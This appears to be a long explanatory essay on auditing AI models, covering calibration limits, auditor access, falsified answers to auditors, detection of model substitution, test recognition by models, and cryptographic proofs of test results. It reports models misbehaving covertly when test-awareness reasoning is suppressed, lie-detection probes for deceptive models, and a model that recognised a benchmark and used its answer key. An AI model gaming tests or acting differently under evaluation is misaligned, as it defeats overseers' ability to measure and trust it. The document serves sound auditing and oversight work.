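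This is a worst-case result about calibration. Every label-free method can go badly wrong on some model, but a particular estimate may still be good. In Wang's tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with questions from 57 subjects, three models tended to be right more often when they were more confident. Their confidence predicted the gap between confidence and accuracy less well, but some of these tests seem to compare only a few confidence bands, so the lack of a correlation is weak evidence.

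Wang also proves that access to a model's internals does not replace labels. Even if an auditor has the weights, the architecture, the training data and m newly labelled cases, the worst-case error of the calibration estimate shrinks no faster than √(ε/m), where ε is the model's error rate. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as many labels. Access to the internals helps only if it shows that the gap between confidence and accuracy follows a simple curve, which the auditor can then estimate from a modest number of labels.

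For an ordinary test with labels, Wang calculates a floor, the smallest difference the test can reliably distinguish from chance. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, for a model with an error rate of about 16%, the floor is 0.006 for accuracy and 0.028 for calibration. Wang's formula gives about 0.025 for the calibration floor from the stated inputs, and because it leaves out a constant factor, both numbers are rough. The calibration floor is still at least four times the accuracy floor on this exam. Halving it also takes eight times as many questions, compared with four times as many for the accuracy floor.

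Testers can get better estimates by choosing questions according to the model's confidence rather than at random. With 2,000 questions chosen this way, Wang's calibration estimates for three models were off by less than 0.01. This method requires a service that returns confidence scores as well as answers.

Wang's estimate for regulators is less convincing. Wang calculates that checking a medical-imaging model's calibration for ten groups, the smallest making up 5% of patients, would require 1.25 million labels, more than the roughly 700,000 available in three large public collections of chest X-rays. But the calculation multiplies by ten, although one random sample would contain patients from all ten groups. Without that multiplication, the same formula gives 125,000 labels.

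### Levels of access and the limits of queries

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the case against relying on queries alone. They distinguish four levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do or see |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit inputs and read outputs |
| Grey-box | See some internal values as well, such as the probabilities behind an answer |
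| White-box | See all the weights and intermediate values (activations), and train the model further |
| Outside-the-box | See how the developer built and deployed the system, including its training data, code and internal test results |

Like Kroll and colleagues, they warn that queries reveal little about inputs nobody has tried. Suppose the hospital's model fails on scans with a faint mark that appears in one scan in a million. A random test of 3,000 scans has a 0.3% chance of including one. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, and use those calculations to search for an input that makes the model fail. Several of the most effective attacks on closed language models began this way on an open model and then worked on the closed one.

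An auditor who can only query a system also can't test its parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. A developer that knows the test can change the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Outside-the-box access helps with other problems, such as finding out whether test cases were in the training data.

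If a rare mark causes the system to misread one scan in a million, accuracy falls by only 0.0001 percentage points. The flaw becomes important if somebody can add the mark on purpose or if a new scanner starts to produce it. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a developer can plant some flaws that no efficient testing of inputs and outputs will find.

Companies have long preferred to give auditors more limited access. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated. It is reasonable for average accuracy, since source code contains no correct diagnoses to test the system against, but not for every property an auditor might want to check.

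The dispute has continued over draft EU rules for evaluating general-purpose models, which would let the European Commission examine model weights and hosting infrastructure as well as query the models. In their responses, Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, supported these powers, while CCIA Europe (2026), an industry association, called them unlimited and disproportionate.

### Falsified answers

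An outside test also depends on the developer returning the model's real answers. Researchers call it fairwashing when a company alters its answers to an auditor to pass an audit, while other users keep getting the original ones. The term comes from fairness audits, where this kind of manipulation is especially easy. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, which gives the company time to prepare.

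Companies can also react to an auditor's queries as they arrive. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search the library for scams. It then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found, so the library looked cleaner to the regulators.

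A company may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. Demographic parity, a common fairness measure, compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision. Suppose an auditor submits 200 cases from each group, and the gap between the groups' rates is one percentage point over the limit. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a point, so the company can bring the gap down to the limit by changing two answers.

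An accuracy test is harder to falsify than a comparison of two groups' approval rates. A company can equalise the rates without knowing which decisions are correct, but to raise its accuracy it has to correct wrong answers. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 scans and the model is 80% accurate. To make it appear 90% accurate, the company would have to find and correct 100 of its 200 errors. It could pay radiologists to read the scans, or use a better model that is too expensive to offer ordinary customers. The hospital can rule out the radiologists by requiring each answer within seconds, but that would not rule out the better model.

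If the test labels leak, a developer can easily game the audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a company that knows the data an auditor will check its answers against can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. Public test sets therefore offer no protection against a dishonest developer.

An auditor can also slip in control cases for which it already knows the model's real answer, for example because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the company changes m of n answers and can't recognise any of the k control cases, the chance of catching it is

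1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

With 20 control cases among 400, the auditor has a 10% chance of noticing two changed answers, but an 88% chance of noticing 40. Godinot and colleagues therefore try to force a dishonest company to change more answers. The company has to answer a much larger set of cases, and the auditor retrieves only some of the answers, using a cryptographic method that hides which ones. Since the company doesn't know where its changes will count, it has to make many more of them for the same effect. Defences like this depend on the auditor being honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers collusion between the company and an auditor, and proposes checking each auditor's reports against its earlier ones.

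### Trading access against data and computing power

Auditors who can't see inside a model may be able to compensate with more queries or more computing power. In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho measured these trade-offs in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained a neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor, and varied how much of the audited model it could see, how many queries it had, and how large it was. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's output. The next level added the raw score or probabilities behind that output, and further levels added the activations of the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

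| | Fairness gap | Falsified answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task for the probe | Estimate how far apart the model's average predictions are for two groups | Decide whether the developer reported the response to this query or to a different one | Decide whether a reply is a lie |
| Audited models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
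| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

Data and computing power mattered most for estimating the fairness gap. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points if the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the auditor needs only the outputs to estimate it.

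How well a probe detected falsified answers depended mainly on how much of the model it could access. To falsify an answer, the researchers replaced the model's real response with its response to a similar input that it had classified the opposite way. A probe that saw only the yes-or-no output did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50, however much data it had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08 to the AUC, and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added another 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and so retains more information about which input the model really received. Extra data stopped helping much after about 100 queries per model.

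For lies, the researchers used conversations in which a language model judged whether a statement was true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had these instructions and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. Nearly all the benefit of inside access came from the hidden layer nearest the output:

| Access | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
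|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | AUC about 0.73 | AUC 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | AUC 0.92 | AUC 0.98 |

On average, thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. The exception was Mistral's model, where more data could compensate and deeper layers also helped. A probe 25 times larger added little.

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model deliberately changes its answer after the user reveals a harmful purpose, two of the detectors did no better than chance. More training data usually made the detectors with inside access slightly worse on new kinds of lies, perhaps because they learned features specific to the original kind.

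These numbers come from controlled experiments. The small classifiers had only five inputs each and learned from artificial data. The trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look somewhat better than they are, though a better method might outperform them with the same resources. All the probes learned from examples with known answers. The fairness probe, for instance, trained on 1,155 similar models whose gaps the researchers had already measured. A real auditor would not have such a training set.

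Goyal and colleagues did not test how well an auditor can estimate accuracy. The closest of their tasks is the fairness gap, because accuracy is also an average that depends on the model's outputs, though accuracy also requires labels. If the hospital trusts the developer to return real answers, it should probably spend its money on more labelled scans before bargaining for access to the model's hidden layers.

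## Whether the tested system is the one in use

Suppose the model classified 900 of 1,000 scans correctly in the hospital's own test. That result describes the software the hospital tested, so it applies to next year's patients only if the same software reads their scans.

The hospital therefore also needs the system documented in the card, the one the tester ran and the one in daily use to be the same in every respect that could noticeably change the accuracy. They can differ in other ways. For example, a new graphics chip may change the eighth decimal place of a score without changing any diagnosis.

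The hospital can run both versions on the same scans to find the largest possible difference in their accuracy on those scans. If the versions give different results on 12 of 1,000 scans, their accuracy on the 1,000 scans differs by at most 1.2 percentage points, because when they agree, both are right or both are wrong. The comparison doesn't require labeled scans.

### What can change between the test and daily use

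A diagnostic model or chatbot has several parts that a provider can change while keeping the product's name:

| Part of the system | How the version in use might differ |
|---|---|
| Weights | The provider runs another model, or has trained the tested one further |
| Compression | The provider stores each weight less precisely to save memory |
| System prompt | A language model gets different standing instructions, which users usually can't see |
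| Filters | Software that blocks certain requests or answers is on in one version and off in the other |
| Routing | The service sends some requests to a cheaper model |
| Tools and settings | One version can search the web, or picks its words more randomly |
| Updates | The developer changes any of these parts after the test |

The same change can reduce one model's accuracy and leave another's almost unaffected. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that compressing weights to eight bits lowered the score of the smaller of two Llama 3 models from 20% to 15% on a mathematics benchmark, while the larger model's score stayed at about 36%.

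A company can apply different filters to different groups of users. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an 11-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report. A test of the filtered public product would not have described the system those contractors were using.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The best-known failure of an identity claim involved Volkswagen's diesel cars. They passed the laboratory test that US regulators use to certify emissions, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and measured their exhaust on ordinary roads.

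They published the results in 2014. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars met the limit on the rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road, except on a hilly rural route.

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its cars contained software that detected the laboratory test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel and ran the full emission controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

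The certificates correctly recorded what the cars did in the laboratory, so more paperwork or a second laboratory test would only have confirmed them. The road tests exposed the problem because the researchers measured the cars in ordinary driving, which they could do without seeing the software. The BMW's results made it unlikely that road driving or the instruments explained the high readings. An excess of 15 times or more is also hard to attribute to chance, even in a sample of only three cars. But the measurements could not show the cause, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year.

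A hospital can do something similar by keeping every result the model gives in ordinary use. At the end of each month, its radiologists label a random sample of the scans without seeing the model's results. Because the hospital draws the sample after the model has produced its results, neither the developer nor the software can treat the sampled scans differently.

### The Llama 4 version on the leaderboard

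In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that it had a rating of 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, enough for second place. The announcement described the entry as an experimental chat version. Meta offered the weights of a different version for download, and that version ranked about 32nd when it was added to the Arena days later. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to voters.

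The votes for the experimental version were real, and its rating may have fairly measured how much people liked it. But the rating gave little information about the model that people could download. Selection among many variants is a different problem, because it can inflate a score even if the company releases the highest-scoring one.

### An election test on two interfaces

Companies can also use a difference between versions to dispute an unfavourable result. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products on questions that voters commonly ask. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the October answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. Claude was wrong or outdated on a third of these questions,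 Copilot on a quarter and ChatGPT on a tenth.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface instead of the public website. According to NPR's report, McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since a system prompt or a web search could easily correct an outdated deadline. The nonprofit's reply would answer the objection, but Gardner's summary of the findings doesn't give separate figures for the two interfaces. A tester could check for a difference by putting the same 200 questions to both on the same day. If Claude were wrong on 33% of them through the developer interface and 20% on the website, the gap would be about three standard errors, which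 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Meta had made a stronger version of this objection to an earlier election test of its Llama 2 model. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* quotes a spokesperson who called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would use a different product, Meta AI. Meta put the same questions to Meta AI, which mostly directed users to official sources. But the test was still relevant to customers of other companies that build products on developer interfaces.

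### How a user can test for substitution

A user who pays for a named model and receives only text can compare that text with output from a trusted copy. Because the output is partly random, the user has to compare many answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a formal test:

1. Collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the trusted copy, and the same number from the service.
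2. For each prompt, count the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). Average this count for pairs from the copy, pairs from the service and mixed pairs.
3. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and repeat the calculation. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the service's output differs from the copy's.

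Suppose two answers from the copy match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 22, and an answer from the copy matches one from the service at 15. The result is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15, or 12. If the service ran the same model with the same settings, all three averages would be about equal, so the result would be close to zero.

In simulations, the test detected changes such as compression and hidden watermarks at a median rate of 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting a mild form of compression, from 32 bits per weight to 16. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per test, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's services failed every test, and Together AI's passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author,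 co-founded Together AI.

A failed test doesn't show that the service is less accurate. On a set of programming tasks, the measured distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. The hospital should treat a failure as a reason to repeat the accuracy test.

### Partial substitution and honest variation

Providers can make substitution harder to detect by doing it only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of answers from a compressed model and 80% from the original, the test's detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. Programs trained to recognise a model's style did no better than guessing at telling a compressed model from the original. Asking the model to identify itself was no more reliable, because a system prompt can instruct it to give another name.

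Cai and colleagues had better results when the service also returned token probabilities, which are very sensitive to changes in the model's weights. But many services don't return these probabilities, and even an honest provider's probabilities vary slightly with the hardware and software. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

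Honest services differ from each other in ways that can look like substitution. One may choose words more randomly than another, or discourage repetition. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published a test in October 2026 that tries to allow for this. The user runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each answer from the service would be if that model had written it:

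z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

s is the surprise of each token, the negative logarithm of its probability. H is the average surprise the claimed model would produce at that point, σ² is the variance of that surprise, and the sums run over all the tokens in the answer. The user then adjusts the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, until the z scores of the whole batch average about zero. This removes most of the effect of legitimate settings, which shift the scores of all the answers together. A substitute model tends to leave a few answers with very high scores.

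The test counts the answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings normally produce. The limit was between five and eight answers out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request. The table shows how often the test detected a service that replaced 10% of its answers:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
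| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Cheaper model from the same family | 89% | 100% |

Each test used 200 requests, cost less than 16 cents in fees, and took a few minutes on a graphics processor. Across 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When Mei and colleagues adapted Gao's test to the same budget and range of honest settings, it never detected 10% substitution, though they were comparing it with their own method.

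However, the test almost never detected one deployment of the previous release on longer answers, even when that deployment supplied a quarter of them. Services that compressed the weights to about four bits also passed the test on short answers.

Substitution that is too rare to detect has a limited effect on average accuracy. If the claimed model is 90% accurate and the substitute is 80% accurate, replacing a random 10% of answers lowers overall accuracy to 89%. The harm could be much greater for some users if the provider replaces the answers to one kind of request, such as long and expensive ones.

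### Evidence from resellers

The comparison is harder when the model's weights are secret, because users have no copy of their own. They can still check a reseller against the developer's official service. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained classifiers to recognise models by features of their answers to 55 questions, including length and accuracy. The classifiers identified 97% of answers from OpenAI's official service as GPT-5. Across nine resellers that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%, and four were below 75%.

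A low share suggests substitution but can't prove it, because a reseller could also lower the share by changing the instructions or cutting the answers short. The figures also cover only the period when the researchers made their measurements.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that bypass regional restrictions, and found 17 of them used in 187 academic papers. They tested three in detail. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a benchmark of medical questions through Google's official service, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. Of 24 model services they checked, 11 failed a test that matches answers to known models. The researchers treat this result as supporting evidence, not proof, that another model was substituted. Whatever the cause, the official score would have badly misled any customer of the three resellers who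 relied on it.

These comparisons don't help a hospital that buys a secret model directly from its developer, since the developer also controls the reference. The hospital can still compare the service's current outputs with earlier ones, which would reveal a later change but not a substitution made before the test. Cryptographic methods can establish more firmly which model is in use if the developer cooperates.

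### Models that recognise a test

Even if all the software stays the same, a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, published in May, define this difference for any measurable behaviour as

ED = P(test) − P(use)

P(test) is a model's average score on a set of tasks under test-like conditions, and P(use) is its average score on the same tasks under conditions like ordinary use. If a model is right 90% of the time in the first setting and 82% in the second, the differential is 8 percentage points. The definition only requires that the test-like features of the input affect the output, not that the model be aware of anything in a philosophical sense.

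Repeating a test and averaging the results can't reveal whether a system performs differently under test-like conditions than in ordinary use. Suppose one model always succeeds under test-like conditions and always fails in ordinary use, while another succeeds half the time in both. On an equal mix of the two conditions, both score 50%. To detect the difference, a tester has to measure the two conditions separately.

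Vishwarupe and colleagues draw their evidence from reports by AI companies. Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems on a software benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. These signs don't show that the model performed differently. Work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, provides stronger evidence because the researchers manipulated a model's reasoning about being tested. The model misbehaved covertly more often when they suppressed this reasoning and less often when they introduced it, though a test with the reasoning suppressed still differs from ordinary use.

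Recognising a test probably affects measured accuracy less than measured conduct, because it doesn't give a system the right answers unless the system can also find them. On a web research benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test it was taking, then found and used the answer key.

The paper sorts claims by how well they survive a known or suspected differential. Applied to accuracy, its rule works like this:

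| Paper's term | Example of a claim | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The model got 900 of 1,000 test cases right | The claim stands for the test conditions |
| Degraded | The model is right 90% of the time in use | The 90% is no longer a reliable estimate, but it gives an upper or lower limit if the direction of the differential is known |
| Inverted | The model is right at least 85% of the time in use | Nothing about ordinary use, if the differential is more than 5 points |
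| Undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the differential | A weakened claim, until someone measures it |

If accuracy is 90% in the test and the differential is 8 points, accuracy in use is 82%, below the promised 85%. Testers may struggle to create conditions close enough to ordinary use to estimate the differential. The hospital's monthly sample avoids this difficulty because its cases come from ordinary use.

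### How long a result stays valid

An update can make a bad test result out of date as well as a good one. The Michigan researchers measured an AUC of 0.63 for the first version of Epic's sepsis model, so that figure does not apply to the version Epic released in November 2022. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when any of those conditions is no longer met. Auditors would review major changes as they happen and continuously monitor parts that change quickly, such as a service's settings.

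For the hospital, those conditions would include the model's version, its threshold and how the software prepares each scan. When the developer announces an update, the hospital can run the 1,000 labelled scans again. Suppose 30 results change, and the new version is right on 18 of those scans and the old version on 12. Accuracy then rises from 90% to 90.6%. If the hospital uses new scans instead, its radiologists can calculate the change in accuracy by labelling only the scans on which the two versions disagree. The hospital should also replace some of the scans from time to time, since a secret test can lose its protection with use.

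Unannounced updates are harder to catch. If the hospital screens 10,000 people a year and repeats the comparison monthly, an untested version could process about 830 people's scans before anyone notices. The hospital can reduce that number by checking more often, or by requiring the developer to keep the tested version running until the hospital has approved its replacement.

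## Cryptographic and hardware evidence for a test result

A developer can prove that a particular model produced a test result without revealing the model's weights. It can attach cryptographic proofs to the model's answers or run the test on a processor that signs the result. The hospital then does not have to trust the developer's claim about which model classified its 1,000 scans.

### Commitments

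A commitment is a short published value that binds the developer to a particular file without revealing it. Developers usually make one with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, such as 256 bits, called a hash. Anyone who has the file can recompute the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the hash, or to find a second file with the same hash. If the developer changes a single weight, the hash changes completely.

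A hash hides a file only if outsiders can't guess its contents. Someone who suspects that a developer is reselling a public model can hash the public model's weights and compare the result with the developer's hash. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

### The commit-then-test protocol

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe how to tie a test score to such a hash. Applied to the hospital's model, with secret labels, a test would go as follows:

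1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, along with the model's architecture, its threshold and the way it prepares each scan.
2. The auditor, who may be the hospital itself, reveals the test scans but not the labels.
3. The developer runs the model on every scan and returns the outputs. With each output comes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed weights produced it and reveals nothing else about them.
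4. The auditor checks the proofs against the commitment.
5. The auditor compares the outputs with the secret labels and counts the matches.

The developer can't alter an answer in step 3, because it could not produce a valid proof for it. This protects much better than a few control cases, which can easily miss a small number of changed answers. The auditor can also publish a commitment to the labels in step 2, so the developer can later confirm that nobody changed them after seeing the outputs.

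The order of the first two steps matters. Suppose the test has only five scans, and a model looks only at the brightness of the brightest spot in each:

| Scan | Brightness | Label | Rule A: flag anything above 50 | Rule B: flag exactly 12, 58 and 77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Diseased | Wrong | Right |
| 2 | 31 | Healthy | Right | Right |
| 3 | 45 | Healthy | Right | Right |
| 4 | 58 | Diseased | Right | Right |
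| 5 | 77 | Diseased | Right | Right |
| Score | | | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A developer that sees the scans before it commits can have its own radiologists label them, then write Rule B and commit to that. All five proofs will be valid, because Rule B did produce those answers. But Rule B will miss almost every diseased patient whose scan was not in the test. A large neural network can memorise 1,000 scans in a similar way. If the developer has to commit first, it can only fit the model to the test by guessing what the scans will be.

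For the same reason, the protocol gives little protection on a public benchmark, whose questions the developer may have known for years. South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model to do well on a known benchmark, honestly prove its score and serve that same model to customers. The model would pass every check even if it performed poorly for those customers.

The auditor should also accept only one commitment per test. A developer that had published ten commitments could run all ten models and prove only the best score, which would bring back the problem of hidden selection. A public record that the test has begun would stop the developer from quietly abandoning it after a bad result. The developer has seen the scans by the end of the test, so the auditor needs new ones for the next version.

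### From a network to a set of constraints

Proof systems work with equations between whole numbers, so the developer has to rewrite the model in that form. Take a single unit of a neural network with two inputs, 4 and 1, and two secret weights, 3 and 2. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products, subtracts 5 and replaces any negative result with zero. The developer records every intermediate value and states a constraint that each step must satisfy:

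| Step | Result | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the first input by its weight | 12 | 4 × 3 − 12 = 0 |
| Multiply the second input by its weight | 2 | 1 × 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Add the products and subtract 5 | 9 | 12 + 2 − 5 − 9 = 0 |
| Replace a negative number with zero | 9 | The pair (9, 9) is in a public table of allowed pairs |

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) arranges these values in a large grid and uses three kinds of constraint: an equation within a row, a requirement that two cells be equal, and a lookup in a table. Equal cells carry the result of one step into the next. Whole numbers don't always divide evenly, so to show that 17 divided by 5 is 3 after rounding down, the developer supplies the remainder, 2, and proves that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and that the remainder is less than 5. Further constraints tie the weights in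 the grid to the commitment.

An auditor who saw the whole grid could check every row, but would also see the weights. The developer therefore encodes the grid's columns as polynomials and commits to those. Certain polynomials built from the columns are identical exactly when every constraint holds. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. The auditor checks whether the polynomials agree at a random point. With a degree of one million and 2¹²⁴ points to choose from, a false computation would pass with a probability of at most 10⁶ / 2¹²⁴, or less than 1 in 10³¹.

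The developer has to commit to the polynomials before it learns the point, for the same reason that it has to commit to the weights before it sees the scans. Many systems calculate the point from a hash of the polynomials' commitments, so the developer can't control it in practice. The developer can then make the proof alone, and anyone can check it later. The developer also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that their values at the point reveal nothing about the weights.

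### Why proving costs more than running

A computer that only runs a network can discard each intermediate value after using it, but a prover has to commit to these values and prove that they are consistent with each other. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion committed values and 700 billion table lookups for one pass of a 16,384-token text through a 32-billion-parameter language model.

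Each operation also takes longer. Graphics processors are built for fast approximate arithmetic with decimals, while proof systems need exact arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at a large prime. Some functions that are easy to compute take a long time to prove, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time for four models with between one and two billion parameters.

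### Early systems

South and colleagues built a tool that can convert almost any standard model into constraints. They measured how long it took to prove and to check one output from each of several small models:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
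| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds |

Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of parameters, so nanoGPT took longer than the larger image generator. The small classifier's results for 1,000 scans could be proved in about 52 minutes. Each nanoGPT output is a single token, so a 100-token answer would take 77 hours to prove unless several machines shared the work. The key file needed to make nanoGPT's proofs was 219 gigabytes.

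The developer can give the auditor every output with its proof, which lets the auditor also calculate results that nobody planned, such as accuracy for each age group. Alternatively, the developer can make one further proof that covers only the final score. This keeps rivals from training a copy of the model on its outputs, but it takes more computation and prevents any other analysis.

Both of these early systems can rely on a one-time set-up that generates secret random numbers, which must then be destroyed because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. To reduce this risk, many people contribute to the numbers in a public ceremony, and the result is safe if at least one of them deletes their share. More than 75 people had taken part in the ceremony available to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues. Newer systems that rely only on hash functions, such as Solberg's, don't need this set-up.

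In Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' protocol, which also covers training, the developer commits to its training data as well as its weights, and proves that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask for the result of any agreed calculation on the hidden data and model. One test checked that no picture in a training set of 1,020 flower photographs closely resembled a copyright holder's picture. The test cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. The same method could show that none of the hospital's test scans was in the training data, without revealing those data.

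Proving the training is usually the most expensive part of an audit. An audit of a small film-recommendation model that required two proven training runs cost $8,456, while one that needed only the finished model's outputs cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision. The protocol reveals the model's architecture and can't detect misleading examples planted in the training data before the developer committed to that data.

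### Proving times in 2025 and 2026

Proofs have since become practical for much larger models. According to Solberg, *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proves a run of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. For the largest model in *zkLLMPoT*, with 13 billion parameters, proving 512 tokens took 131 seconds, counting only the parts of the computation that the proofs cover. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for that model.

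Solberg's own system, published in November 2026, proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. At public rental prices this costs 6.4 cents, so 1,000 test questions of that length would cost $64 and take about 26 hours. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

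Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg reports a rate of 111 tokens per second on one processor, or about nine seconds for a text of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof covers only the single token that follows the text, which is enough for the answer to a multiple-choice question but not for an essay. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time per processor at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary deployment needs to process the same text.

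| System | Parameters | What one proof covers | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | One token | 46 minutes | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | One run of the model | Under 15 minutes | Yes |
| Qu and colleagues, 2025 | About 0.1 billion | One run of the model | 22 seconds | Yes |
| *zkLLMPoT*, 2026 | 13 billion | Parts of a run on 512 tokens | 131 seconds | Yes |
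| FlashProve, 2026 | 401 billion | The token after a text of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average | Yes |
| Solberg, 2026 | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |

The times come from different machines and the proofs cover different amounts of work, so the table is better evidence of the overall trend than of which system is fastest. Some published times are only projections. *NanoZK* (2026) projects about two minutes for GPT-2 with 12 machines in parallel, but it measured only attention layers up to a third as wide as GPT-2's and complete blocks up to a sixth as wide.

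### Whole-number versions of a model

These proofs need whole numbers, so they usually cover a rounded version of the model instead of the one the developer normally runs. Rounding often reduces accuracy only slightly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues reported losses of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three image tasks. Solberg's rounded version of one language model chose the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time, but his versions of two others scored within 1.6 points of the originals on the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

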